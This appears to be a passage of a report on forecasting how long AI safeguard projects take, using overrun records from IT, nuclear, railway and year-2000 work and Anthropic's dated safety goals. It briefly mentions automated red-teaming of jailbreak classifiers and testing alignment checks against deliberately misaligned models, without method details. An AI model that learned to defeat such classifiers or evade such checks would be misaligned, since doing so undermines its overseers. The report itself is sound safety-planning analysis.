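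*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a case study of a budget prepared with the method, argues that trying to eliminate bias is futile because bias is part of how projects take shape. People still choose the reference class and the project's place in it, so a team that wants a short estimate can get one. That is a good reason to have someone outside the team make those choices, but it doesn't make the plan a better forecast than past projects.

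The evidence supports starting a safeguard project's schedule estimate from how long past projects took. It doesn't support very precise estimates, and none of these studies tested the method on work like safeguards.

### A project belongs to many classes

The main objection to reference class forecasting is that there is no single correct class. A project to build a jailbreak classifier could be compared with past software projects, machine-learning projects, security projects or the company's own projects, and each class can give a different estimate. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

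The choice of reference class can change the estimate considerably. In the Department for Transport's data, the P80 schedule overrun was 58% among 1,318 IT projects worldwide and 140% among the 36 British ones. A twelve-month British IT project therefore needs 19 months by the first class and almost 29 by the second, and both classes are reasonable choices.

Kahneman and Tversky used book sales to illustrate the trade-off between having many past cases and having similar ones. A publisher forecasting a book's sales could look at all hardcover novels, which provide plenty of data but bear little resemblance to the new book, or at the same author's earlier books, which are very similar but may be too few to show the full range. Kahneman and Tversky suggested forecasting the percentage overrun instead of the duration. A classifier and a secure data centre take very different amounts of time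 to build, but both teams had to estimate unfamiliar work, and the percentage overrun shows how well such teams estimate.

The department tests whether classes differ before combining them. It pooled bridges and tunnels because their overruns were not significantly different, and it considers fewer than 20 projects too few for a proper forecast. De Reyck and colleagues pointed out that small samples can hide real differences. They also criticised the focus on medians, because two classes can have the same median but very different tails. That criticism matters a lot for safeguards, where planners care mostly about the P80 and P90.

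Estimates from small classes are also unstable. The ten invented ratios in the earlier example have a P80 of 1.6, but leaving out one project raises it to 2.1 in eight of the ten cases. For a one-year plan, that is 25 months instead of 19. De Reyck and colleagues recommended a version of this check. If the P80 changes a lot depending on which project is left out, the planner should quote a range.

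Even a well-chosen class of past projects can mislead. The students with the computer assignment remembered finishing similar work about a day before the deadline, but they finished this one several days early. A prediction based on those memories would have been too pessimistic. Buehler and colleagues didn't know whether the memories were wrong or the assignment was less similar than it seemed.

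Even so, going back to the plan is no safer. Taking a twelve-month plan at face value means assuming a reference class in which every project finishes on time. In the department's worldwide schedule data, the P80 was above the planned duration for every type of project except the purchase of railway vehicles. A planner who is unsure whether the right P80 is 1.5 or 2.4 times the planned duration can therefore still know that 1.0 is too low.

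### Choosing a class for a safeguard

Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam interviewed 76 project managers to find out what makes projects similar (*Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, 2021). For finding projects similar to a safeguard project, industry labels such as "software" are probably less useful than the features that make the work run late. Four of these features seem most important.

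One is novelty. If the team has built this kind of safeguard before, its own earlier projects are the natural class, even if there are too few to use alone. If nobody has built one, as with security against state-level thieves, the class should consist of first attempts, including those that teams abandoned. Kahneman's curriculum expert knew how long the successful teams had taken, but the 40% that gave up were just as relevant to his own team.

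Hostile testing makes long overruns more likely, because a failed test sends the work back for fixes and retesting. Suppose the twelve-month plan has ten months of building and one two-month round of attacks, and each round has a 50% chance of finding something serious that takes another two-month round to fix and retest. The P50 is still 12 months, but the P80 is 16 and the P90 is 18. Past projects that had to pass a test only once, with nobody attacking the system, won't show this pattern.

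Some safeguards need many departments to act. A classifier may stay mostly within one team, but limits on access to model weights change how researchers, engineers and contractors all work. If five departments each have a 90% chance of doing their part on time, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five will is only 59%. A company-wide change to systems is a better comparison for such safeguards than a new product feature, even if the feature's code is more similar.

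Outside approval adds waiting time that the team can't shorten by working harder. If the project isn't finished until it has that approval, the planner should look for past projects that also had to wait for a regulator or auditor.

The table compares some candidate classes on these features. The entries are rough judgements.

| Past projects | First of their kind | Attackers test the result | Many departments | Outside approval |
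|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine software releases | Seldom | Seldom | Sometimes | Seldom |
| Company-wide security upgrades | Sometimes | Often | Usually | Sometimes |
| Safety retrofits at nuclear plants | Sometimes | Seldom | Usually | Usually |
| Railway lines | Seldom | No | Usually | Usually |

No class fits on all four, so the planner will probably need two or three and should report the uplift from each. If a twelve-month safeguard has a P80 of 19 months in one class and 25 in another, the planner can plan for 25 or explain why the slower class is a poor match. The planner should write down the choice of classes before anyone calculates the ratios, because afterwards it is very easy to find reasons why the slow projects were different.

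## Overrun records from construction, software and safety retrofits

Most published overrun figures concern money, but a planner who wants a safeguard date needs figures about time. In one sample of 1,471 IT projects, the average cost overrun was 27%. One project in six did far worse, with an average cost overrun of 200% and an average schedule overrun of almost 70%. A planner who mistook the 200% for a delay would stretch a twelve-month plan to 36 months, when a 70% schedule overrun would bring it to only about 20. The 27% average also describes neither group of projects, because if a sixth of them averaged 200%, the others must have averaged about 8% under budget.

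Ratios and percentage increases are just as easy to confuse. Brown, Lux and Cowan (2023), in *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to fusion power plant cost estimates*, describe the rise in the cost of London's Crossrail railway from £14.8 billion to £18.9 billion as a 128% increase. The ratio was 1.28, so the increase was 28%.

There is less data on schedules than on costs, but schedules are easier to compare. Costs need adjusting for inflation, exchange rates and financing terms, as *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) points out, while durations do not.

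### Schedule overruns by type of project

The Department for Transport's 2020 update covers time and cost, and measures time from approval of the full business case to opening. The table converts its percentages to ratios of actual to planned values.

| Type of project | Projects with schedule data | Schedule P50 | Schedule P80 | Cost P50 | Cost P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 1.19 | 1.60 |
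| Roads | 340 | 1.11 | 1.57 | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 1.04 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.62 |
| Buildings | 112 | 1.05 | 1.68 | 1.13 | 1.84 |
| IT | 1,318 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Railway vehicles | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.64 |

No fixed rule converts a cost overrun into a delay. Railway vehicles usually arrived on time and well over budget, while the slower road projects overran more in time than in money. Apart from the vehicles, the median project was on time or up to a fifth late, but the P80 was between 1.4 and 1.7, so a planner who used the medians would underestimate the risk of a long delay.

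The update also reports average schedule overruns of 28% for both rail and IT. Those averages leave out the fastest and slowest 5% of projects, so they are of very little use for estimating the tail. The 36 British IT projects, which had a P80 of 2.40, also had a P50 of 1.51, much higher than that of the worldwide IT projects.

Nuclear projects run later than any other projects in the table except British IT. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), which a Swiss energy foundation commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, pools data on 177 new power plants and 23 waste stores.

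| | P50 | P80 | P90 | P95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule ratio (200 projects) | 1.40 | 2.04 | 2.45 | 2.63 |
| Cost ratio (216 projects) | 1.67 | 3.02 | 3.81 | 5.27 |

A one-year plan would need 24 months at the 80th percentile (P80) of nuclear schedule overruns and 36 months at the P80 of cost overruns. The slowest project took 23 times as long as planned. Late projects tended to cost more, but the correlation between schedule and cost overruns was only 0.39, so a large cost overrun is a rather poor guide to how late a project was.

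Before combining the plants and the waste stores, the consultants tested whether their overruns differed. They found no significant difference in cost or time, although with only 14 stores for high-level waste and nine for other waste, only a large difference would have shown up. In the same test, underground mines had clearly smaller cost overruns than the nuclear projects, but their delays were not significantly different. The consultants left the mines out to keep the same projects in both forecasts. A planner forecasting only time could have included them, because projects can be grouped for schedule even when their cost overruns differ.

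Overruns also varied by reactor type. *Reference Class Forecasting*, a technical annex by Oxford Global Projects for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, gives a median schedule ratio of 1.40 for both common kinds of water-cooled reactor and 2.42 for the eleven reactors cooled with pressurised heavy water. Reactors that opened in the 1980s overran by more than earlier ones, and those that opened from the 1990s onwards overran by more still. One plausible reason is that regulators kept raising safety requirements during construction. If so, the nuclear record already includes something like the rising requirement that safeguard teams face.

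In the annex, the five first-of-a-kind reactors with schedule data ran significantly less late than repeat builds. This may be because builders allow more time for something they have never done. Oxford Global Projects considers five reactors too few for a reliable forecast. The result is a reason not to add an allowance for novelty to a ratio from past projects without evidence that novel projects in that class ran later.

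### Software and the missing average

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects from companies and US government agencies, with estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, and projects were about as likely to come in under budget as over. The mean was 1.8 because a few projects went far over budget. The worst was a small job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

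The researchers found that the large cost overruns follow a power law. In a power-law tail, the share of projects beyond a given ratio falls by the same factor each time the ratio doubles:

**share of projects beyond ratio *x* = constant × *x*^(−*k*)**

The tail exponent *k* sets how fast the share of projects falls as the cost ratio rises. For cost ratios above 2.0, *k* is 1.3, so about 41% of projects that cost more than twice their estimate also cost more than four times it, and about 41% of those cost more than eight times it. A normal distribution would make overruns that large almost impossible.

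Some papers report this exponent as *k*, which describes the share of projects beyond each ratio, and others as *k* + 1, which describes the density of projects at each ratio. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the density form, so their 2.3 for the cost tail means *k* is 1.3. A tail has no stable average when *k* is 1 or less, which is the same as a density exponent of 2 or less.

We can see why by dividing the tail into bands, from 2 to 4 times the estimate, from 4 to 8, from 8 to 16 and so on. Each band has fewer projects than the one before, but their ratios are twice as large.

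| Tail | *k* | Projects in each band, relative to the band before | Amount each band adds to the average, relative to the band before |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT schedules | 2.3 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| IT costs above 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Invented example | 0.8 | 0.57 | 1.15 |

With *k* at 0.8, every band adds more than the last, and the total grows without limit. Any real list of projects is finite, so it still has an average. But that average depends mostly on whether the list includes a giant overrun, and it tends to rise as the list gets longer, so waiting for more data doesn't give a stable estimate.

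Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the average cost overrun for IT projects does not exist, but their figures support a weaker claim. The fit that covers most of the tail has a *k* of 1.3, which allows an average, though an unsteady one. The exponent is too low for an average to exist only when the fit starts somewhere between 7 and 19 times the estimate, where there are few projects to fit.

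The schedule tail matters more for lead time, and it is thinner. The researchers had schedule data for 962 projects and found a *k* of 2.3 for ratios of actual to planned time above 1.08. At that value the average is stable. Of the projects more than 8% late, the fitted curve puts about 24% beyond twice the planned time, 10% beyond three times and 3% beyond five times. Their test could not rule out a power law, but that does not confirm one. Little's earlier study of 106 software projects at one company, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues review, found that a lognormal distribution fitted the schedule ratios. That distribution is also right-skewed, but extreme values are less common. The average project in Little's data took twice as long as estimated, and the slowest took nearly seven times as long.

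The choice between the two curves has little effect on the P80, because both pass close to the data there, but it does affect estimates of the worst case. Under a power law, the largest ratio in the record keeps growing with the number of projects. With ten times as many projects, the expected largest cost ratio would be nearly six times as big, and the expected largest schedule ratio 2.7 times as big. The slowest of ten past safeguards would therefore be a poor guide to the slowest of the next hundred.

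Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that these tails arise because the parts of an IT system depend on each other. They simulated a system of 300 components that each cost one unit. In each run, one component overran by a random amount, and every component connected to it overran by the same amount. Over 5,000 runs, the total costs had a power-law tail, although the initial overruns did not. Assuming equal overruns probably exaggerates the effect. Interdependence is still a second reason to expect worse overruns from controls on access to model weights than from a classifier, because those controls touch many systems, and a problem in one can spread to the others.

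### Projects that never finish

Flyvbjerg and colleagues left terminated projects out of their sample because organisations seldom keep final figures for them. Only 29 of the 367 firms they approached provided data, and they suspect that firms willing to share their results perform better than the rest.

The software researcher Magne Jørgensen estimates in *How to identify risky IT projects* that between 10% and 20% of IT projects are never completed or bring the client little or no benefit. An ineffective safeguard belongs in the same category as an unfinished one, since neither protects anybody.

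Leaving out projects that never deliver changes the P80 a great deal. If 15% of projects never deliver, a P80 taken from finished projects covers only 68% of all projects started (80% of the remaining 85%). To cover 80% of all projects started, the planner needs the 94th percentile of the finished ones. In the worldwide IT record, the schedule P80 is 1.58. If higher ratios become rarer at the same rate as in the 962 projects, the 94th percentile is about 2.7.

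| Share of projects that never deliver | Schedule ratio that covers 80% of all projects started | Twelve-month plan becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 | 19 months |
| 10% | 2.0 | 24 months |
| 15% | 2.7 | 32 months |
| 20% | None | No finite allowance is enough |

These figures are probably too pessimistic for safeguards. Companies cancel many IT projects because they no longer want the result, whereas a developer with a dangerous model on the way will still want its safeguard. But if a team cannot make a safeguard work at all, more lead time will not help, and the developer needs a different safeguard to fall back on.

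In his slides, Jørgensen also explains part of why software ratios are high. He reports a survey of people who had just estimated the effort needed for four software systems. When asked what they had meant by an estimate, 37% chose the effort they would need with almost no problems, 27% the most likely effort, and only 5% the effort they were as likely to exceed as not. Ratios measured against best-case estimates include ordinary problems as well as unusual ones, so applying a software ratio to a safeguard team's true median estimate will add too much time.

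### Delays that build up from single tasks

A construction schedule can contain thousands of tasks, and most of them can slip a little without moving the end date. Planners call this slack "float". In *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, Vazquez (2023) used 118 construction schedules with at least 1,000 tasks each to work out how delays to single tasks add up to a late project. The schedules are real, but Vazquez calculated the delays from a formula that he and colleagues had fitted earlier to records of late tasks. In that formula, longer tasks are more likely to be late, and a few tasks are very late.

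His method treats a project as no more than *z* days late only if no task is later than its float plus *z*. Multiplying the chances for all the tasks gives the chance for the project. When there are many tasks, the answer depends almost entirely on the worst delay among them, and it takes a simple form:

**chance that the project is at most *z* days late = exp(−*c* / *z*)**

Here *c* is a typical delay for that project. Under the formula, the P50 delay is 1.4 times *c*, the P80 is 4.5 times and the P90 is 9.5 times. The tail exponent *k* is exactly 1, so the distribution has no finite average.

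The nuclear record gives a rough check on that shape. Its P80 delay was 2.6 times its P50, close to the 3.1 that Vazquez's formula predicts. But its P95 delay was only 4.1 times its P50, compared with 13.5 in the formula, so extreme delays seem to be much less common than the formula implies.

The modelled delays are also far too long. For most of the 118 projects, the model gives about a 95% chance of finishing at least ten years late. These delays are hard to reconcile with the Department for Transport's figures, in which four out of five roads took at most 57% longer than planned. Part of the reason may be that the model doesn't account for managers bringing in more crews or reordering the work when a task slips.

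Two of Vazquez's results could help a planner if they hold for real delays. Setting every task's float to zero made no visible difference to the project's delay, because the delays that matter are much longer than the float. Slack scattered through a safeguard plan may therefore protect the end date less than the same number of months kept together in the gap. He also questions the usual practice of dividing each delay by the planned duration before comparing projects. When he instead scaled delays using the number of tasks and the length of the longest task, 16% of projects had unusually large modelled delays, compared with 30% when he divided by duration. He says this method still needs testing on historical delays. Until then, a planner can reduce the problem by not mixing very short projects with very long ones.

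### Safety work with a legal deadline

Safety retrofits resemble safeguard work more than new railways do, because an organisation has to add protection to something it is already running. The best-documented American example is positive train control, a system that stops trains automatically to prevent collisions, speeding derailments and movements into work zones. In 2008, Congress required railways to install it by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain hazardous materials.

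In October 2015, two months before the deadline for positive train control, Congress moved it to the end of 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement on Positive Train Control Implementation*, a railway could get up to two more years if by then it had installed all the hardware, acquired the radio spectrum, trained the relevant staff and begun running or demonstrating the system. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that the system was operating on all 57,536 required miles, "prior to the statutory deadline". This was true of the third deadline, at the end of 2020.

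| Deadline | Measured from | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | Law of 2008 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| End of 2018 | Extension of October 2015 | 1.6 |
| End of 2020 | Extension of October 2015 | 1.0 |

The first ratio is a range because it depends on which date in 2008 is counted as the start. Seven years into the work, Congress set a new deadline, and the work overran it by about the same ratio as the original. The new estimate was no more accurate, even though everybody involved knew far more about the job by then.

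The railways also show how much a schedule depends on what counts as finished. At the end of 2018 the system was running on 71% of the required miles, but only four of the 41 railways said they had finished. The others needed up to two more years, and the seven largest wanted the time mainly for their tenants, the other companies whose trains use their tracks. A tenant's locomotive has to communicate with the host's equipment, so no railway could finish alone. AI developers have a similar problem when partners host their models. The Federal Railroad Administration reported coverage of 96.3% at the end of 2019 and 99.6% by 30 September 2020, with about 223 miles still to go. The last few percent took most of a year, and a similar delay would matter for AI safeguards because a dangerous model is not well protected while any copy lacks them.

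Each railway can also count as a separate entry in the record. Measured from 2008, four finished at a ratio of about 1.4 or less, and the other 37 finished at ratios between 1.4 and 1.7, so both the P50 and the P80 lie in that range. The range is narrow, probably because all 41 railways worked under the same law with the same extensions, so they are weaker evidence than 41 unrelated projects would be. The baseline was also a date that legislators chose rather than an engineering estimate, which makes it similar to a capability date, since a safeguard team doesn't choose that either.

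After the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator required each plant to build a backup facility from which staff could keep a reactor under control after a terrorist attack, such as a deliberate aircraft crash. Operators had five years from the approval of a reactor's construction plan. In 2019 several of them said they would be late, and the regulator refused an extension. The Sendai 1 reactor shut down in March 2020, when its five years ran out, and restarted that November once its facility was ready. The restart came about 68 months after approval, against the 60 allowed, a ratio of 1.1. The regulator had already relaxed the rule once, by moving the start of the five years from July 2013, when the new standards took effect, to the approval date. Measured from July 2013, the ratio is about 1.5.

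The American railways kept running trains without the full system for five years after the first deadline. Sendai 1 instead stopped producing electricity for eight months, so it did not run past its deadline without the protection. A developer that holds a model back until its safeguard is ready is in the same position as Sendai's owner. It is hard to tell from one reactor whether a strict deadline speeds up the work, but a shutdown date that the regulator won't move gives the owner a strong reason to finish.

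### Meeting a date that could not move

Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have read 00 as 1900, so organisations around the world had to repair them by 1 January 2000, a deadline no legislature could postpone. Most essential systems worked when the date arrived. Measured against that deadline, the work had an overrun ratio of about 1.0, which looks much better than the ratio for any retrofit.

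They met the date partly by doing less. Organisations repaired their essential systems first and left others for later or scrapped them. Many programmers also used a shortcut called windowing instead of the thorough repair, which was to store all four digits of the year everywhere. A windowed program reads two-digit years below some cut-off, say 30, as 2000 to 2029 and the rest as 1930 to 1999. Windowing is much quicker, but the fault returns when the cut-off year arrives. Organisations also added a great deal of money and staff, including retired programmers who knew the old languages, and prepared manual procedures in case a repair failed. US federal agencies had an earlier target of March 1999 for their most important systems, and some of them missed it. Those agencies needed the nine months between that target and the real deadline, which were a gap in the sense used here.

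A safeguard team facing a fixed date could do the same. It could protect against biological weapons first and other dangers later or, until a better classifier is ready, use a crude filter that blocks many harmless requests. But nobody was trying to defeat the year-2000 repairs, and programmers could test them in advance by setting a computer's clock forward. The date was also certain decades ahead, so each organisation could work backwards from it. With an uncertain capability date, a team may not know that it should start cutting scope until it is too late to choose what to cut.

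### Mixing classes when none fits

Fusion energy planners face a harder version of the safeguard planner's problem, because nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant. STEP, Britain's programme to build a prototype, commissioned a reference class of more than 250 projects from many sectors, worth over $600 billion. Brown and colleagues, who work on the programme, say the class gave them a P50 for both cost and time, but the figures are confidential. Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, list the kinds of projects in such classes, including nuclear fission plants, large scientific facilities such as the CERN particle physics laboratory, space missions and major transport schemes. They doubt that patterns of risk carry over neatly from one sector to another, but see no other practical way to base a correction on evidence.

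Brown and colleagues also checked the confidential result against a handful of public projects chosen for similar scale, complexity and novelty. They got a cost uplift of 118% and suggested that fusion plants might add more than 100% to early cost estimates. The 118% covers only cost, and the sample is far smaller than the 20 to 30 projects they cite as a minimum. Their slip over Crossrail is also a reason to check whether 118% is an uplift or a ratio.

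Fusion projects provide a small but useful record of overruns. The National Compact Stellarator Experiment, an American fusion device, was cancelled after its costs rose far beyond early estimates that outsiders had checked. Its engineers had badly underestimated how much rework the parts would need to meet the quality requirements. AI safeguards that have to pass attack tests face the same risk of underestimated rework.

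Putting every project into one list is the simplest way to mix classes, but the class with the most records then dominates. If a planner pooled the 1,318 IT projects with the 200 nuclear ones, the nuclear projects would make up only 13% of the list, for no better reason than that they are rarer. It makes more sense to give each class a weight according to how closely it resembles the safeguard. The planner then looks for the ratio that only 20% of projects exceed, counting each class by its weight. With equal weights for IT and nuclear projects:

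| Schedule ratio | IT projects slower than this | Nuclear projects slower than this | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 19% | 45% | 32% |
| 1.77 | 15% | 35% | 25% |
| 1.89 | 13% | 25% | 19% |
| 2.04 | 11% | 20% | 16% |

The blended P80 is about 1.9, so a safeguard planned for twelve months would need 23. The IT column is again based on the assumption that ratios above the P80 become rarer at the same rate as they did in the 962 projects. Averaging the two P80s gives 1.8, which is slightly too low, and the error could be much larger for classes that differ more. Pooling all the projects in one list gives about 1.7.

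The exact weights affect the P80 less than the choice of which classes to include, so a planner can spend less time arguing over them. Giving IT three quarters of the weight produces a P80 of about 1.8, and giving nuclear three quarters produces about 2.0, a difference of about two months on a one-year plan. Leaving out the nuclear projects lowers the P80 to 1.6.

The table below lists the candidate reference classes, with rough judgements of how closely each resembles AI safeguard projects. None of the classes consists of work that skilled attackers then tried to defeat.

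| Candidate class | Schedule P50 | Schedule P80 | Evidence | Likeness to safeguard work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT projects, worldwide | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1,318 projects | Fair: similar engineering, but the record omits abandoned projects |
| IT projects, British | 1.51 | 2.40 | 36 projects | Fair: same kind of work, small sample |
| Nuclear plants and waste stores | 1.40 | 2.04 | 200 projects | Fair: strict outside approval, but mostly physical construction |
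| Positive train control | 1.4 to 1.7 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 41 railways under one law | Good: safety system added to a running operation, with partners and outside certification |
| Anti-terrorism facilities at Japanese reactors | No data | No data | Sendai 1 alone: 1.1, or 1.5 against the first rule | Good: operation stops if the protection is late |
| Year-2000 repairs | No data | No data | Essential work met the date, with reduced scope | Fair: urgent software work, but a known date and no attackers |
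| Buildings | 1.05 | 1.68 | 112 projects | Poor, except for secure data centres |
| Railway lines | 1.20 | 1.61 | 133 projects | Poor |
| Mixed class for fusion plants | Confidential | No data | More than 250 projects | Fair: first attempts at something new |
| Company-wide security upgrades | No data | No data | No published record | Very good |
| Software that must pass repeated attack tests | No data | No data | No published record | Very good |

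## What AI developers' safeguard schedules show

AI developers have made a small number of dated public safety promises, mostly in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. These are the closest substitute for the missing records of security upgrades and attack-tested software.

### Six closed goals at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists when the company set each former goal, when the goal was due and when the company considered the work finished. Counting the days between these dates gives six overrun ratios.

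| Goal | Set in 2026 | Planned days | Actual days | Ratio | What Anthropic had at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 19 February | 316 | 229 | 0.72 | A tool for attacking its own classifiers |
| Policy roadmap | 19 February | 132 | 111 | 0.84 | A published proposal |
| Data-retention report | 19 February | 41 | 38 | 0.93 | An internal report |
| Inference verification | 2 April | 181 | 181 | 1.00 | A prototype |
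| Launch of security research | 19 February | 41 | 42 | 1.02 | Two projects under way |
| High-security environment, first phase | 2 April | 43 | 181 | 4.2 | An inventory and some test environments |

Anthropic finished its policy roadmap early but logged it as complete on 8 July, a week after the deadline. The ratio of 1.05 based on that log entry therefore needs correcting. The framework for governing advanced AI in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* met the goal, and Quartz (2026) reported its publication on 10 June, three weeks before the deadline. Because work can be logged after it is finished, a reviewer should look for the product itself.

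The median ratio is 0.96 and the mean is 1.45. Five of the six goals finished at 1.02 or less, so the P80 is 1.02, and a planner who relied on it would add about nine days to a one-year plan. The sixth goal took more than four times as long as planned.

### Why goals ran late or early

The slow goal was part of a project to find out what Anthropic's main work would look like under extreme security, including isolated networks. The first phase was an inventory of the parts needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, due on 15 May. On 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September. It had decided to put the resources into broader security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety, and had come to doubt that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years.

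The decision may well have been right, but for lead time, a delay because staff are building another safeguard matters as much as one caused by a technical problem. Plans seldom allow for this kind of delay because it doesn't arise from any task on the project's own list.

Anthropic also cut the scope. The project description included physical security controls to match the isolated networks, but in October the company reported that it had not focused on them, "in favor of other work". It had spent most of its effort on prototype environments that show how much the restrictions slow people down, which went beyond the promised inventory. It judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". A strict record would give the phase a ratio of 4.2 and list the physical controls as unfinished.

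The project that finished early was in red-teaming, where Anthropic had to match the combined ability of its bug-bounty participants to find jailbreaks. Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Across the 24 combinations of question and classifier, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

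Automation probably explains the early finish, although Anthropic doesn't give a reason. Collecting the human results for comparison took 144 of the project's 229 days. Anthropic had promised a method focused on chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison it reported used only the biological classifiers.

The data-retention report was about customers whose conversations Anthropic does not store, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished the report on 29 March and gave itself six weeks to set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May it announced that it wouldn't, because it was starting a major project to change its data practices for certain future models and thought internal processes would keep the work moving without a public date. The report has a ratio of 0.93, but the project that would improve the safeguard has no ratio, and may never get one, because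 it has no public date.

Inference verification checks that an answer came from a particular set of model weights, which would reveal whether an attacker had swapped or altered the model. Anthropic first called this goal "provable inference" but dropped the name because it suggested too narrow an approach. The prototype runs on the systems that serve real users. While building it, Anthropic also began signing all its internal token traffic (the text fragments its models read and write), which has caught one harmless fault. Of the six goals, this one came closest to a working protection.

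Anthropic reported completing both the prototype and the slow first phase on 30 September, the day they were due. Work rarely ends on the exact day of its deadline by chance. More likely, the teams adjusted how much they did to meet the date, or the company checked progress that day and judged it sufficient. Either way, a planner can learn less about how long the work needed from a ratio of exactly 1.0 than from one of 0.93 or 1.02.

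Anthropic's stated confidence did not reliably predict the results. It was "highly confident" about the data-retention report and the launch of the security projects, which finished close to their target dates, but only moderately confident about the red-teaming goal, which it met almost three months early.

### The retired goal and the open ones

Anthropic removed a seventh goal from the Roadmap without completing it. For this goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", Anthropic had promised to keep its published description of Claude's intended character up to date, review a sample of its training data for conflicts with that description, and test thoroughly whether its alignment checks would catch a misaligned model. The goal was due on 1 October. Anthropic retired it on 19 October while the company considers which alignment goals work best.

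Anthropic had kept the document current and used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in all its recent assessments. It had tested its alignment arguments against deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It stopped routine reviews of training data because they found nothing that other checks had missed. Anthropic had expected the interpretability work to be the harder part and had high confidence in the rest, but the shortfall it reported was in the testing against misaligned models.

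Anthropic set the goal 224 days before its target date and retired it on day 242, so the ratio of actual to planned time should be recorded as "at least 1.08". The true ratio could be much higher, because nobody knows when the testing would have become as extensive as planned.

In the October version of the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) lists five open goals.

| Open goal | Due | Planned days |
|---|---|---|
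| Policy proposal on giving outside evaluators deeper access | 15 December 2026 | 57 |
| Automated investigation of attacks by users | 1 January 2027 | 316 |
| Central records of AI development, with AI looking for threats | 1 January 2027 | 316 |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | 88 |
| Broad hardening of internal security | 1 July 2027 | 497 |

Some of these goals are easier to complete than others. Anthropic can complete the framework on pace by publicly explaining why it decided against one. The hardening goal requires a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, and the public Roadmap has redactions, so outsiders may not be able to confirm whether Anthropic has met it.

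A young record also looks better than it should, because quick projects enter it first. Three February goals shared the target of 1 January 2027, but only red-teaming is in the table of ratios, because it finished early. The other two are still open, and if they run late, their ratios won't enter the record for months. If both finished at 1.5, the median would hardly change, at 1.01, but the P80 would rise from 1.02 to 1.5.

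Anthropic considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could do the work of large, top-tier research teams in areas such as energy and weapons development. It expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. If the ability did arrive that early, the two goals due on 1 January would provide almost no lead time, and the hardening goal would be months late even if it ran to plan. Early 2027 is the earliest date Anthropic considers plausible, not a median forecast, so the actual lead time may be longer.

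### Dates and wording that changed

The target date had one real change between versions of the Roadmap, from 15 May to 30 September. The first phase took all 148 days between 5 May and the new date, for a ratio of 1.0. Someone who first opened the Roadmap in June would therefore have found the goal on schedule.

The 5 May version of Anthropic (2026) also gave 15 September as a target for the security projects. In July, Anthropic changed the date to 30 September and called the earlier one a typing error. That is believable, because the list of updates on the same page already gave 30 September.

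The other target dates have not moved. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter post by thezvi from the time of the launch, lists six of them, and all six match the dates in Anthropic's current Roadmap or its archive.

Anthropic changed the content of some commitments but kept their stated time limits. It had promised to update its public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it changed this to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the new text, which can make the deadline later. The company described this as a clarification. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms to its hardening goal but kept the July 2027 date. If it meets that goal late, the time spent on the additions counts as delay from expanded requirements.

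### How much weight six goals can bear

One of the six goals slipped, and the standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying slip rate runs from under 1% to 64%. Without that goal, the mean ratio for the other five is 0.90, which would suggest that Anthropic habitually finishes early.

The 4.2 ratio also depends on how short the plan was. The first phase was planned for 43 days and finished 138 days late, but the same delay would be a 38% overrun on a one-year project. Moving staff elsewhere probably delays a project by a similar number of months whatever its planned length, so multiplying a one-year plan by 4.2 would be a mistake. However, managers have more chances to move staff off a longer project. Across all six goals, Anthropic planned 754 days of work and took 782, a ratio of 1.04.

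The start dates matter less. Anthropic dates the February goals to the 19th, five days before the policy that created the Roadmap took effect, and counting from the later date changes each ratio by at most about 0.01. The work may have begun well before either date, but Anthropic has published nothing that shows when it did.

A more serious limit is that none of the goals ended with a new safeguard running on every relevant model after an attack test, which is the endpoint that matters for lead time. Two ended in documents, another in the start of other projects, and the rest in prototypes or a testing tool. A team can release a report on its due date by thinning the analysis, but it has to keep working on a classifier that fails its attack test. The six ratios are therefore probably lower than the ratios for finished protections would be.

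Anthropic also decided for itself whether it had met each goal. Williams and Freund note that the company expects falling short to "reflect poorly" on it, which gives it a reason to work hard but also to set deadlines it can easily meet and grade itself generously. thezvi criticized the policy as a whole because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then judges whether the argument is good. Anthropic did choose to publish the slip and the thin alignment testing, so its grading was not simply self-serving.

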